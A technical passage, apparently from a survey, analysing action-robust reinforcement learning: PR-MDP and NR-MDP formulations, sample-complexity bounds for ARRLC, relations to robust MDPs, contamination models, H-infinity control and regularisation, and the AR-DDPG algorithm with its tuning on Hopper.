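Since a PR-MDP is a two-player zero-sum game, general solvers for such games also apply. Nash-VI, from *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), finds an approximate equilibrium in about $SABH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $B$ is the number of actions available to the adversary. The extra factor of $B$ arises because a general solver must collect data on every pair of actions.

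In a PR-MDP, only one action takes effect at each step, and its consequences are the same whether the agent or the adversary chose it. One observation of "step down" therefore helps both of them evaluate that action. In Cliff Walking, the learner has to learn about four actions in each state instead of 16 pairs of agent and adversary actions.

The factor $AB$ may be avoidable for general solvers too. The known lower bound for general zero-sum games grows with $A+B$, and the 2020 paper left closing the gap as an open problem. *V-Learning* (2021) achieves a sample complexity linear in $A$ by letting the two players learn separately, but as Liu and colleagues note, its bound contains $H^5$.

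### Is ARRLC optimal when the adversary is real?

Liu and colleagues call their bounds minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can improve on them for the hardest problems by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In the published version of 2024, they also conclude that action robustness comes "without additional complexity costs". The upper bound supports this, since it has the same order as the best possible bound for ordinary MDPs.

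The lower bound has a weaker justification. Liu and colleagues argue that because a PR-MDP with $\alpha=0$ is an ordinary MDP, for which every algorithm needs at least order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same limit applies to PR-MDPs. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) makes a similar argument for games by giving one player a single action, which reduces the game to an ordinary MDP. Such an argument proves the bound for a class of problems that includes the special case, so no algorithm can do better for every $\alpha$. It doesn't show whether problems with $\alpha=0.2$ are easier.

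At $\alpha=1$, all the agent's policies are equally good, so the agent needs no data. The bound for ARRLC doesn't contain $\alpha$, so it is the same even in this case.

In a closely related model, robustness reduces the cost much earlier. Lu and colleagues study robust MDPs whose transition probabilities may lie anywhere within total-variation distance $\rho$ of the training ones. Under an assumption that rules out the unreachable states described above, their algorithm needs about

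$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\cdot\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With $H=100$ and $\rho=0.2$, that is a twentieth of the number at $\rho=0$. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which assumes a simulator that the learner can query in any state, also finds that total-variation robustness always makes learning cheaper. With a different measure of distance, the $\chi^2$ divergence, robust learning can cost far more than ordinary learning. A lower bound at zero uncertainty is therefore no safe guide to what happens above zero.

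For the PR-MDP, though, a short argument suggests that Liu and colleagues are right for any fixed $\alpha$ that isn't close to 1. The argument uses an environment in which the agent makes only one choice that matters per episode, at a random time and in a random state. The choice leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Every action reaches the good state with probability $1/2$, except for one that reaches it with probability $1/2 + \Delta$. At all other times every action has the same effect, so takeovers do no harm.

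- There are about $SH$ combinations of state and step, and finding the better action in one of them takes about $A/\Delta^2$ tries.
- A wrong choice costs about $(1-\alpha)\Delta H$, because the agent's choice takes effect only with probability $1-\alpha$.
- For the shortfall to be about $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ must therefore be about $\varepsilon/((1-\alpha)H)$.

Multiplying the number of combinations by the number of tries gives

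$$SH\cdot\frac{A}{\Delta^2}\approx(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$ the factor $(1-\alpha)^2$ is only a constant, 0.64. At $\alpha=0.99$ it is 0.0001, and the bound for ARRLC might be far too high.

The example also shows why the two models differ. An adversary that controls the transitions can send the agent to the worst state at any step with probability $\rho$, so looking much further ahead than $1/\rho$ steps helps little. The adversary in a PR-MDP can only use the available actions, and where none of them does harm, rewards far in the future matter as much as they do without an adversary.

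### Cliff Walking and a pendulum

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on Cliff Walking and on Inverted Pendulum, where a cart earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. They trained with $\alpha=0.2$ and episodes of 100 steps. In the tests, they replaced each action, with some probability, by either a random action or a fixed one. The fixed action was a step down in Cliff Walking and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left in Inverted Pendulum. Each result is an average over 100 episodes.

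ARRLC earned much more reward overall than the non-robust ORLC. It also converged in fewer episodes than Q(κ), the method of Klima and colleagues, with the same $\alpha$. The comparison with Q(κ) favours ARRLC to some extent, because ARRLC replans with all its data after every episode, while Q(κ) uses each transition once. This replanning adds computing time, and a hundred training episodes took about 5 seconds in Cliff Walking and 22 seconds for the pendulum on one processor core.

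None of the test adversaries was the worst case. Pushing a cart to the left sometimes helps to balance the pole, and in the last column of Cliff Walking a step down brings the agent closer to the goal or onto it. The tests therefore show better performance under two plausible faults, but they don't measure the robust value that the theory bounds. The pendulum also has continuous positions and speeds, which a tabular method has to divide into cells, and the guarantee doesn't account for the resulting error.

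### Beyond tables

Most recent theory for larger problems concerns uncertain transitions rather than uncertain actions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) replaces the number of states in the regret bound with a measure of the complexity of the learner's value functions, and this measure is finite for linear functions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu, Wang and Xu) proves a lower bound for the linear case that changes with the level of uncertainty. A learner applying such methods to a PR-MDP would have to prepare for every transition model within distance $\alpha$, including many that no takeover could produce.

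Learning from recordings raises a different problem, because a high return may reflect a weak adversary rather than a good action. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* with a small game in which one action guarantees the agent a return of 1 and another guarantees only 0. The adversary in the recordings moved at random, so both actions sometimes earned the top return of 6, and the riskier one had the higher average. A decision transformer, a network that learns which actions preceded a given return, then fails to select the safe action when asked for a return of 6.

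Tang and colleagues correct the recorded returns before training the network. They fit a value estimate using a squared error that penalises overestimates 99 times as heavily as underestimates, which moves the estimate towards the worst outcome that followed each action. For example, if an action led to 0 and 10 equally often, an ordinary squared error would give 5, while this one gives 0.1. A second estimate, which penalises underestimates more heavily, represents the agent's best reply at the next step. On MuJoCo tasks set up as NR-MDPs, the resulting policies withstood a range of adversaries better than earlier decision transformers did. But the correction can use only attacks that appear in the recordings, so it can't reveal a weakness that the recorded adversary never exploited.

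*Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) reduces the computing time of online learning in the NR-MDP rather than the number of samples. It replaces the adversary's network with a search for the worst action among the corners of the action range, which cut the time for 1,000 training steps on Hopper from 6.54 to 3.69 seconds. A sample bound like ARRLC's would be harder to prove for the NR-MDP because the actions are continuous, which makes $A$ infinite, and because the backward planning step would have to solve a game in every state instead of taking one maximum and one minimum. The two players could still share data as they do in a PR-MDP, since the outcome depends only on the executed action.

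## Which model errors action robustness covers

Designers usually worry more about model errors, such as a wrong mass or a floor that is more slippery than the simulator's, than about a real adversary. Action robustness protects against a model error only if an adversary could have caused the same effect by changing the agent's actions.

### The robust MDP inside a PR-MDP

Fix the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ and treat its takeovers as part of the environment. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with

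$$P_{\bar\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b\mid s)P(s'\mid s,b),$$
$$r_{\bar\pi}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b\mid s)\,r(s,b).$$

This model is a mixture of the true model, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the behaviour that $\bar\pi$ would induce, with weight $\alpha$. The agent's policy has the same expected return in this model as the mixture policy has in the true one, because expected rewards and transition probabilities match at every step. The worst adversary therefore corresponds to the worst model of this form, and a PR-MDP is a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains one model for each $\bar\pi$.

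The set is rectangular because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that strong duality holds for sets of transition models that are closed, bounded, convex and rectangular by state. The agent may have to randomise for such sets, although it never has to in a PR-MDP.

### One adversarial action sets both reward and transition

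Tessler and colleagues state this equivalence slightly differently. They define a set of mixed transition rules and a set of mixed rewards, then minimize over the two sets separately. Read literally, this lets the adversary combine one action's reward with another action's next state.

A small example shows that this matters. Action $x$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action $y$ gives 0 and leads to a state worth 1 whatever anyone does there. With $\gamma=0.9$, $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0.9. At $\alpha=0.1$ the agent chooses $x$ in either version of the problem, but the values differ:

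- If the choices are tied, the adversary's best move is $y$, and the value is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.9=0.99$.
- If the choices are free, the adversary takes the reward of $y$, which is 0, and the ending of $x$. The value is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.90$.

The difference can also change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can go from an earlier state either to this state or to another with a guaranteed value of 0.95. It should go to this state if the choices are tied and to the other if they are free.

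The appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy. When Tessler and colleagues turn the PR-MDP into a two-player game, a single adversarial action $b$ determines both the reward and the transition. In their argument for the robust MDP, the adversary instead chooses the dynamics and the reward directly, but they never require both choices to come from the same $\bar\pi$. The equivalence is correct if that requirement is added. Otherwise, the robust MDP has a larger uncertainty set, and its value is equal or lower. The two versions agree if all actions in a state earn the same reward, or if they all lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

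Tying rewards to transitions can make a robust MDP much harder to solve. Grand-Clément constructs a tied set for which evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard, by encoding the search for the largest fully connected group in a network. The reward in that construction depends on the next state, so the adversary affects both the probability of reaching a state and the reward for reaching it, and the expected reward multiplies the two. In a PR-MDP, the expected reward and the transition probabilities are each linear in the adversary's action probabilities, so the worst case is still a single minimum over actions.

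### When the next state can be anything

The contamination model looks very similar but leads to different behaviour. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, borrow it from robust statistics. With probability $1-\alpha$ the next state follows the training model, and with probability $\alpha$ it follows any distribution the adversary likes. Their Q-learning method moves its estimate towards

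$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{\tilde s}\max_{a'}Q(\tilde s,a')\Big].$$

Gaskett's target, which Klima and colleagues also use, includes the value of the worst action in the next state $s'$, whereas Wang and Zou's includes the value of the worst state anywhere. Wang and Zou prove that their method converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also uses this model, partly because the worst case is easy to compute.

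In the edge-or-path example, the worst state is the end of the episode, which is worth 0. At $\alpha=0.1$ the contamination model gives

$$v_{\text{edge}}=1+0.9\times0.9\,v_{\text{edge}}=\frac{1}{0.19}\approx5.26,\qquad v_{\text{path}}=\frac{0.8}{0.19}\approx4.21.$$

| Model | Edge | Path | Agent prefers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No adversary | 10 | 8 | edge |
| PR-MDP, $\alpha=0.1$ | 4.74 | 7.2 | path |
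| Contamination, $\alpha=0.1$ | 5.26 | 4.21 | edge |

The path is safe in a PR-MDP because no action available there ends the episode. The contamination adversary doesn't need such an action. It can end the episode from the path as easily as from the edge, so the path loses its advantage, and the edge pays more per step. (The edge is worth a little more here than in the PR-MDP because contamination leaves the current reward alone.)

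The general reason is visible in the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]\Big\}+\gamma\alpha\min_{\tilde s}v(\tilde s).$$

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect any decision. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) uses this to prove that a contamination-robust policy is the optimal policy of the ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-\alpha)$, which here is 0.81 instead of 0.9. The agent becomes more impatient but no more careful about where it stands. In a PR-MDP the corresponding term is $\alpha\min_bQ(s,b)$, which is low at the edge and high on the path.

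That paper presents the result as a limitation of the contamination model. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) treats the same result as an advantage, because standard methods can then solve the robust problem. Its setting has a failure state worth 0, so the last term disappears.

Limiting the total-variation distance between transition rules wouldn't change the preference in this example, because every move there is deterministic, and in that case the set of rules within distance $\alpha$ is the same as the contamination set. In general the total-variation set is larger. A larger set can't improve the worst case, so Wang and Zou are wrong to call the total-variation set less conservative because of its size.

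The right answer depends on the threat. The path is safer if the danger is that the agent's own controller may misfire. But if a gust of wind can blow the agent off the path, the PR-MDP underestimates the path's risk. The contamination model includes the gust but assumes that the agent is equally exposed everywhere, which is rarely true.

### A heavier mass as a weaker motor

For the NR-MDP, consider a point mass $m$ that slides without friction under a motor force. The agent commands $a$, a fraction of the maximum force $F$. If the adversary always plays zero, the acceleration is

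$$\dot v=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,aF}{m}=\frac{aF}{m/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ this is exactly the motion of a mass about 11% larger. An adversary that plays $-a$ reduces the force to $0.8a$, which corresponds to a mass 25% larger, and intermediate choices cover every mass between the true one and that limit. A deterministic agent's robust value at $\alpha=0.1$ is therefore a lower bound on the value it achieves with any mass in this range, if the reward depends only on the motion. If the reward includes a penalty on force, the match is no longer exact, because the penalty applies to the blended action in the NR-MDP but to the full command on a real heavy robot.

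The NR-MDP only partly covers robots that are lighter than expected, although Tessler and colleagues associate it with robots that are "heavier or lighter". A mass 10% smaller accelerates as though the force were $a/0.9$. At full command that is 1.11 times the maximum, and no blend of permitted actions exceeds the maximum. The adversary can imitate the lighter mass only for commands up to about 0.47, because $0.9a+0.1b$ cannot equal $a/0.9$ for larger ones. An additive adversary with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can imitate it for commands up to 0.9.

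When a motor lifts the mass straight up, an adversary that plays zero gives $\dot v=0.9aF/m-g$, which again matches a mass 11% larger, because gravity accelerates all masses equally. Extra weight is a problem when it upsets a balance. For example, a lift might have a cabin and counterweight of 100 kg each and a motor that can pull with 400 newtons in either direction. A 5 kg load in the cabin adds only 2.5% to the moving mass, but it pulls down with 49 newtons even when the motor is idle. To imitate this when the agent's command is zero, the adversary would have to apply about 48 newtons, and at $\alpha=0.1$ its limit is 40. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this load, although it covers a uniform 11% increase in mass.

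A further difficulty with many-jointed robots is that some parts have no motor of their own. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) lists the properties its simulator varied while training a walking robot, and these make a useful checklist of realistic errors. The right-hand column assumes the policy commands torques and faces an NR-MDP adversary with $\alpha=0.1$.

| Property | Range in training | What the adversary can imitate |
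|---|---|---|
| Motor strength | 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal | all weaker motors in the range; stronger ones only up to half of full command |
| Extra mass on the body | 0 to 3 kg | only the part of the effect that leg torques can produce |
| Friction coefficient | 0 to 2 | little of the effect of a slippery floor |
| Delay in sensing its own joints | 0.2 to 0.4 s | the delay, if the late command is close enough to the current one |

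Action robustness can cover the sensor delay, because a wrong or late reading affects the robot's motion only by making the controller choose a different action. The guarantee holds as long as this change in action stays within the adversary's limit. If the controller's commands change sharply with its readings, a very small sensor error could change the action by more than that limit.

In both formulations, the adversary cannot reproduce the effect of a new wall in a robot's way or a gust that blows a walker off a path, because no available action has that effect.

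### What H-infinity control covers instead

H-infinity control doesn't have this restriction. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the standard linear system as

$$\dot s=As+B_1w+B_2a,$$

where the matrix $B_2$ describes how the controller's action $a$ moves the system and $B_1$ describes how the disturbance $w$ does. An additive action adversary is the special case $B_1=B_2$, in which disturbances enter only through the motors. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, shows why a separate $B_1$ is useful. Wind can push it sideways at once, but its rotors can do so only after the craft has tilted. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies the H-infinity game to such a drone.

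Action-robust problems also limit the adversary differently from H-infinity control. They cap the size of the disturbance without penalizing it, whereas H-infinity control allows a disturbance of any size but penalizes the adversary for it. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trains a disturber with such a penalty, as Morimoto and Doya did. *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game* (2017) measures a controller's robustness by the lowest penalty at which it still performs acceptably. A very high penalty makes the adversary do nothing, and lowering it allows larger disturbances.

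*Taming the Adversary* notes that an adversary can raise the cost indefinitely by applying larger disturbances, unless those disturbances are bounded or penalized. The paper divides the cost by the squared size of the disturbances, a ratio inspired by H-infinity control, but states that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee.

A one-step example shows how a charge and a bound lead to different disturbances. Let $x$ be the distance from a target after the controller has acted, and let the cost be $(x+w)^2$. An adversary with a bound of 0.1 always pushes by 0.1 away from the target. An adversary that pays $c^2w^2$, with $c>1$, maximises $(x+w)^2-c^2w^2$ and chooses

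$$w=\frac{x}{c^2-1}.$$

With $c^2=11$, this adversary pushes by a tenth of the distance to the target, so its push is small near the target and large far away. Many modelling errors behave like this. If the true mass is 11% larger than the modelled mass, this has the effect of removing a tenth of whatever force the agent commands, so the error disappears when the agent commands no force. The bounded adversary can reproduce such errors up to its limit, but it can also push constantly at the target, so training against it may make the agent more cautious than necessary.

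Beyond the limit, an action-robust agent has no guarantee. An H-infinity controller's guarantee weakens gradually, because it bounds the error in proportion to the disturbance. But the classical theory behind this guarantee is for linear systems, and a walking robot is highly nonlinear.

### Is action robustness a form of regularisation?

Tessler and colleagues found that action-robust training often improved nominal performance too, and suggested that it acts as an implicit regulariser. Regularisation adds a penalty to an objective to steer learning away from certain solutions, and in supervised learning it often improves results on new data.

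A PR-MDP does contain a penalty. Its Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which Liu and colleagues derived for finite episodes, can take the form

$$v^\pi_\alpha(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi_\alpha(s,a)\big]-\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi_\alpha(s,a)\big]-\min_bQ^\pi_\alpha(s,b)\Big).$$

The penalty is $\alpha$ times the difference in value between the agent's usual action and the worst one. In the cliff example with $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is 0.53 at the edge and 0.08 on the path. The agent learns to avoid states where a single wrong action greatly reduces the return.

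Later theorems established a formal link between robustness and regularisation, but for other uncertainty sets. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that a robust MDP with uncertain rewards is the same problem as an ordinary MDP with a penalty on the policy. The extended version, by Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, gives the penalty explicitly for the case where the vector of reward errors in each state has length at most $\rho_r$ and the errors in the transition rule have length at most $\rho_P$:

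$$\rho_r\lVert\pi_s\rVert+\gamma\,\rho_P\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert.$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. The second term depends on the value function as well as the policy, hence the name "twice regularized".

The penalty saves time by replacing a search for the worst model. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search. But the proof that the method converges requires small transition errors. With 25 states and $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho_P$ must be below about 0.022.

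This penalty favours randomising. The length of $\pi_s$ is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for an even choice between two actions. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the episode then ends, and $\rho_r=0.5$. Always choosing the better action guarantees 0.5, whereas choosing evenly guarantees $0.95-0.354\approx0.60$. The PR-MDP penalty never makes randomising worthwhile, since it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The two penalties discourage different things, so the theorem for one doesn't explain the effects of the other. The uncertainty sets also differ, because Derman and colleagues let reward and transition errors vary independently, while a PR-MDP ties them together.

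Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, start from a regulariser that practitioners already use. Maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Their first theorem shows that a policy's reward plus entropy equals its worst-case reward over a certain set of altered reward functions. Their second concerns altered transitions. Write $J(\pi;p,r)$ for expected reward plus entropy under transition rule $p$, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let all rewards be positive. Then

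$$\min_{\tilde p}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\ \ge\ T\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)\big),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a],$$

where $\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. To prepare for altered transitions, one should therefore train on the pessimistic reward $\bar r$ rather than on $r$ itself. The result is a lower bound, not an equivalence, and computing $\bar r$ generally requires knowledge of the dynamics. The set of altered transitions grows with the randomness of the policy, which suggests using a large entropy bonus.

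The experiments support the idea that randomness can help with changes that an action adversary cannot produce. In one, a robot arm that had learned to push a puck to a goal was tested with an obstacle added. The standard agent always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent used many routes and often got past. In a peg-insertion task, the hole was moved to the most damaging position found by a search. Both agents coped with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded at 1.5 to 2 centimetres. With a large entropy bonus, the method was also at least competitive with the PR-MDP and NR-MDP agents on robots of changed mass. This shows that a regulariser can provide robustness, the reverse of the 2019 suggestion. Eysenbach and Levine also warn that their set differs from those of H-infinity control, so an agent robust in one sense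 may not be robust in the other.

The NR-MDP has a better claim to be a regulariser in the everyday sense. For a small additive perturbation of a smooth Q-function,

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}Q(s,a+\delta)\approx Q(s,a)-\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_i}(s,a)\right|,$$

so the adversary penalises actions where the Q-function is steep. At a peak the slope is zero and the curvature matters instead. Suppose one peak has height 1 and falls off as $50d^2$ with distance $d$, while another has height 0.9 and falls off as $5d^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the first guarantees only 0.5 and the second 0.85, so the agent chooses the lower, broader peak. That could help a neural network, whose critic may show narrow peaks that are only estimation errors. TD3 smooths its targets for much the same reason.

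The theorems support the suggestion that robustness and regularisation are closely related, but they don't explain the improvement in nominal performance that prompted it. With exact solutions, a penalty can't improve nominal performance, because the ordinary optimal policy already achieves the highest return when nothing interferes. Any gain must come from effects on imperfect training, such as better exploration or a critic that makes fewer errors.

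## Action-Robust DDPG and its results on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues found the unexpected gain in nominal performance in 2019, in experiments with Action-Robust DDPG (AR-DDPG). They made this method by adding a second actor, the adversary, to DDPG. Its PR-MDP and NR-MDP versions share most of their steps.

### One step of training

AR-DDPG trains three networks. The agent $\mu_\theta$ and the adversary $\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}$ each turn a state into a single action, and the critic $Q$ estimates the long-term reward of an action. Both players can use the same critic because the reward and the next state depend only on the executed action.

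At every time step, the algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. It forms an action. In the PR-MDP this is $\mu_\theta(s)$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and $\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)$ otherwise. In the NR-MDP it is the blend $(1-\alpha)\mu_\theta(s)+\alpha\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)$.
2. The robot executes the action, and the algorithm stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a buffer.
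3. The algorithm repeats the following $N$ times: draw a batch of stored transitions, adjust the agent's network to raise the critic's estimate, and fit the critic to its targets.
4. It draws one more batch and adjusts the adversary's network to lower the critic's estimate.
5. It moves a slow copy of each network a little towards the current version.

The slow copies supply the critic's targets. Without them, according to OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, the targets would depend on the same parameters that the algorithm is training, which would make training unstable.

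The printed pseudocode for AR-DDPG contains small errors. It omits the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ from the critic's loss and does not indicate that the adversary's update is a gradient descent step. The paper's text makes clear what was intended in both places.

### What the critic learns

Write $Q^-$, $\mu^-$ and $\bar\mu^-$ for the slow copies. The critic's target in the PR-MDP is

$$y=r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q^-(s',\mu^-(s'))+\alpha\,Q^-(s',\bar\mu^-(s'))\big],$$

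and in the NR-MDP it is

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q^-\big(s',(1-\alpha)\mu^-(s')+\alpha\bar\mu^-(s')\big).$$

The PR-MDP target uses a weighted average of the critic's values for the agent's and adversary's actions, whereas the NR-MDP target uses the critic's value for the weighted average of the two actions. Suppose that in the next state the agent would command 0.5 and the adversary −1, and that the critic outputs 10 and 2 for these actions. With $\alpha=0.1$, the averaged action is 0.35, for which the critic outputs, say, 9.5. If the reward is 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the PR-MDP target is $1+0.99\times9.2\approx10.11$ and the NR-MDP target is $1+0.99\times9.5\approx10.41$. The ordinary DDPG target would be $1+0.99\times10=10.90$.

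The PR-MDP target is the same as in Q(κ), except that it uses the value of the adversary network's action instead of the minimum over all actions, which is hard to compute for continuous torques. If the network hasn't found the worst action, the target is too high and the agent prepares for a weaker adversary than $\alpha$ implies.

AR-DDPG needs the executed action in its buffer. If the buffer held the agent's chosen action instead, the critic would get no data on the adversary's actions, and the adversary would have nothing to learn from. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018), by Shani, Efroni and Mannor, describes a Q-learning method that does record the chosen action, although a random action replaces it with probability $\alpha$. The resulting Q-function gives the value of choosing an action, with the risk of replacement already included, which suits a single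 learner.

### The two policy gradients

Proposition 5 of the 2019 paper extends the deterministic policy gradient to both formulations. In the PR-MDP, the value of a state is

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,\mu_\theta(s))+\alpha\,Q(s,\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)).$$

A small change in $\theta$ alters the agent's action in $s$, which affects only the left-hand term. It also alters the agent's actions in later states, which affects both terms through $Q$. Expanding the value of each later state in the same way leaves one contribution for every state that play reaches:

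$$\nabla_\theta J=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big],$$
$$\nabla_{\bar\theta}J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\nabla_{\bar\theta}\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big|_{a=\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)}\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the discounted frequency with which the mixture policy visits each state. The agent ascends the first gradient and the adversary descends the second.

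The adversary's current action doesn't appear in the agent's gradient, because only one of the two actions takes effect at each step. The adversary still influences the agent's learning, because $Q$ includes the harm from later takeovers and $\rho$ includes the states that takeovers lead to.

The NR-MDP uses the same weights, $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, but both players use the slope of the critic at the blended action, which can reverse the direction of learning. In the earlier game, where the reward is the square of the executed action, let $\alpha=0.1$. If the agent commands 0.05, the slope at its own action is positive and would push it towards 1. But if the adversary plays −1, the robot executes $0.045-0.1=-0.055$, where the slope is negative, so the NR-MDP gradient pushes the agent towards −1. This is sensible as long as the adversary keeps playing −1, because its action then helps the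 agent.

At $\alpha=0.1$, the weights multiply the agent's gradient by 0.9 and the adversary's by 0.1. Tessler and colleagues compare the agent's factor in the PR-MDP to a change of learning rate. But Kamalaruban and colleagues report that the 2019 experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor almost cancels out. How fast the two players learn relative to each other depends mainly on $N$, the number of agent updates per adversary update.

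### Departures from the theory

AR-DDPG is modeled on Soft PR-PI, the policy-iteration method in which the agent finds its best reply to the adversary before the adversary takes a small step. With neural networks, it is hard to tell when the agent has found its best reply, so AR-DDPG trains the agent for $N$ gradient steps instead. The agent may therefore still be far from its best reply when the adversary moves.

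AR-DDPG's adversary step differs from Soft PR-PI's in the kind of change it makes, as well as in accuracy. In Soft PR-PI, an adversary that always plays −1 and finds that 1 is more harmful would next play 1 with a small probability and −1 otherwise. A deterministic network can't represent this mixture, so its action has to move gradually from −1 towards 1. If the actions in between are less harmful than −1, the gradient pushes the action back towards −1 and the adversary never reaches 1. AR-DDPG can therefore miss the most harmful action even in a PR-MDP, where a deterministic adversary is good enough.

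The agent has the same limitation in the NR-MDP, where it can substantially lower the agent's reward. In the squared-reward game with an exact critic and a slow adversary, the gradients take the agent to one end of the range and the adversary to the other. They stay there instead of cycling as policy iteration does. However, the agent earns only 0.64, while randomising would guarantee 0.81.

The same game shows why the agent should usually learn faster than the adversary. As long as the agent's command is within about 0.11 of zero, a fast adversary can hold the executed action at 0, where the slope is zero, so the agent stops learning and earns nothing. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that learning can get stuck in a similar way in a game where the agent chooses $x$, the adversary chooses $y$, and the payoff is $x^2y^2-xy$. Gradient learning that starts where $xy>0.5$ ends at a point where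 $xy=0.5$ and the payoff is −0.25, although the agent could raise it to 0 by choosing $x=0$.

The critic adds errors of its own, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to either version. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and call the approach a heuristic.

### Tuning on Hopper

The method has three settings: the adversary's strength $\alpha$, the number of agent updates $N$, and the type of exploration noise. Tessler and colleagues compared no noise, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, and parameter noise. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise adds a slowly drifting random disturbance to the actions, so successive disturbances are similar. Parameter noise perturbs the weights of both players' networks instead of their actions.

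They tuned the settings on Hopper, the one-legged jumper, varying one at a time. For each configuration, they trained agents from five random seeds and tested them over 100 episodes. The tests had no adversary, but they used robot masses that had not occurred in training. The baseline was DDPG with parameter noise, the best of the non-robust methods on Hopper.

| Setting | Values tried | Chosen for the PR-MDP | Chosen for the NR-MDP |
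|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent updates per adversary update, $N$ | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Exploration noise | none, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck, parameter | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | none |

Changing one setting at a time takes fewer experiments than a full search, which would require 60 combinations per formulation, but it can miss settings that work only together. That is a real possibility here, because $\alpha$ and $N$ both affect how hard the adversary is to beat.

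There is also some doubt about the update ratio. Kamalaruban and colleagues, whose implementation builds on the 2019 code, describe the recommended ratio as 1:1 between actor and critic updates. This fits the agent, which the pseudocode updates as often as the critic, but not the adversary. The values of $N$ in the table don't include a 1:1 ratio between agent and adversary.

At $\alpha=0.2$, agents in the PR-MDP still did better than the baseline on Hopper, while agents in the NR-MDP failed to learn anything useful. This is probably because the NR-MDP adversary interferes at every step. When the agent commands full torque and the adversary opposes it, the robot gets 80% of full torque at $\alpha=0.1$ but only 60% at $\alpha=0.2$, which may be too little for a good jump. In the PR-MDP at $\alpha=0.2$, four in five commands still go through at full strength. The two formulations are therefore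 not equally difficult at the same $\alpha$, which should be considered when comparing their results.

Both kinds of robust agent also beat the baseline when they trained without exploration noise and the baseline trained with it. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the adversary alone provides enough exploration. This is easier to believe for the PR-MDP, where random takeovers send the robot to unfamiliar states. In the NR-MDP without noise, both networks are deterministic, so the same state always leads to the same action until one of the networks changes.

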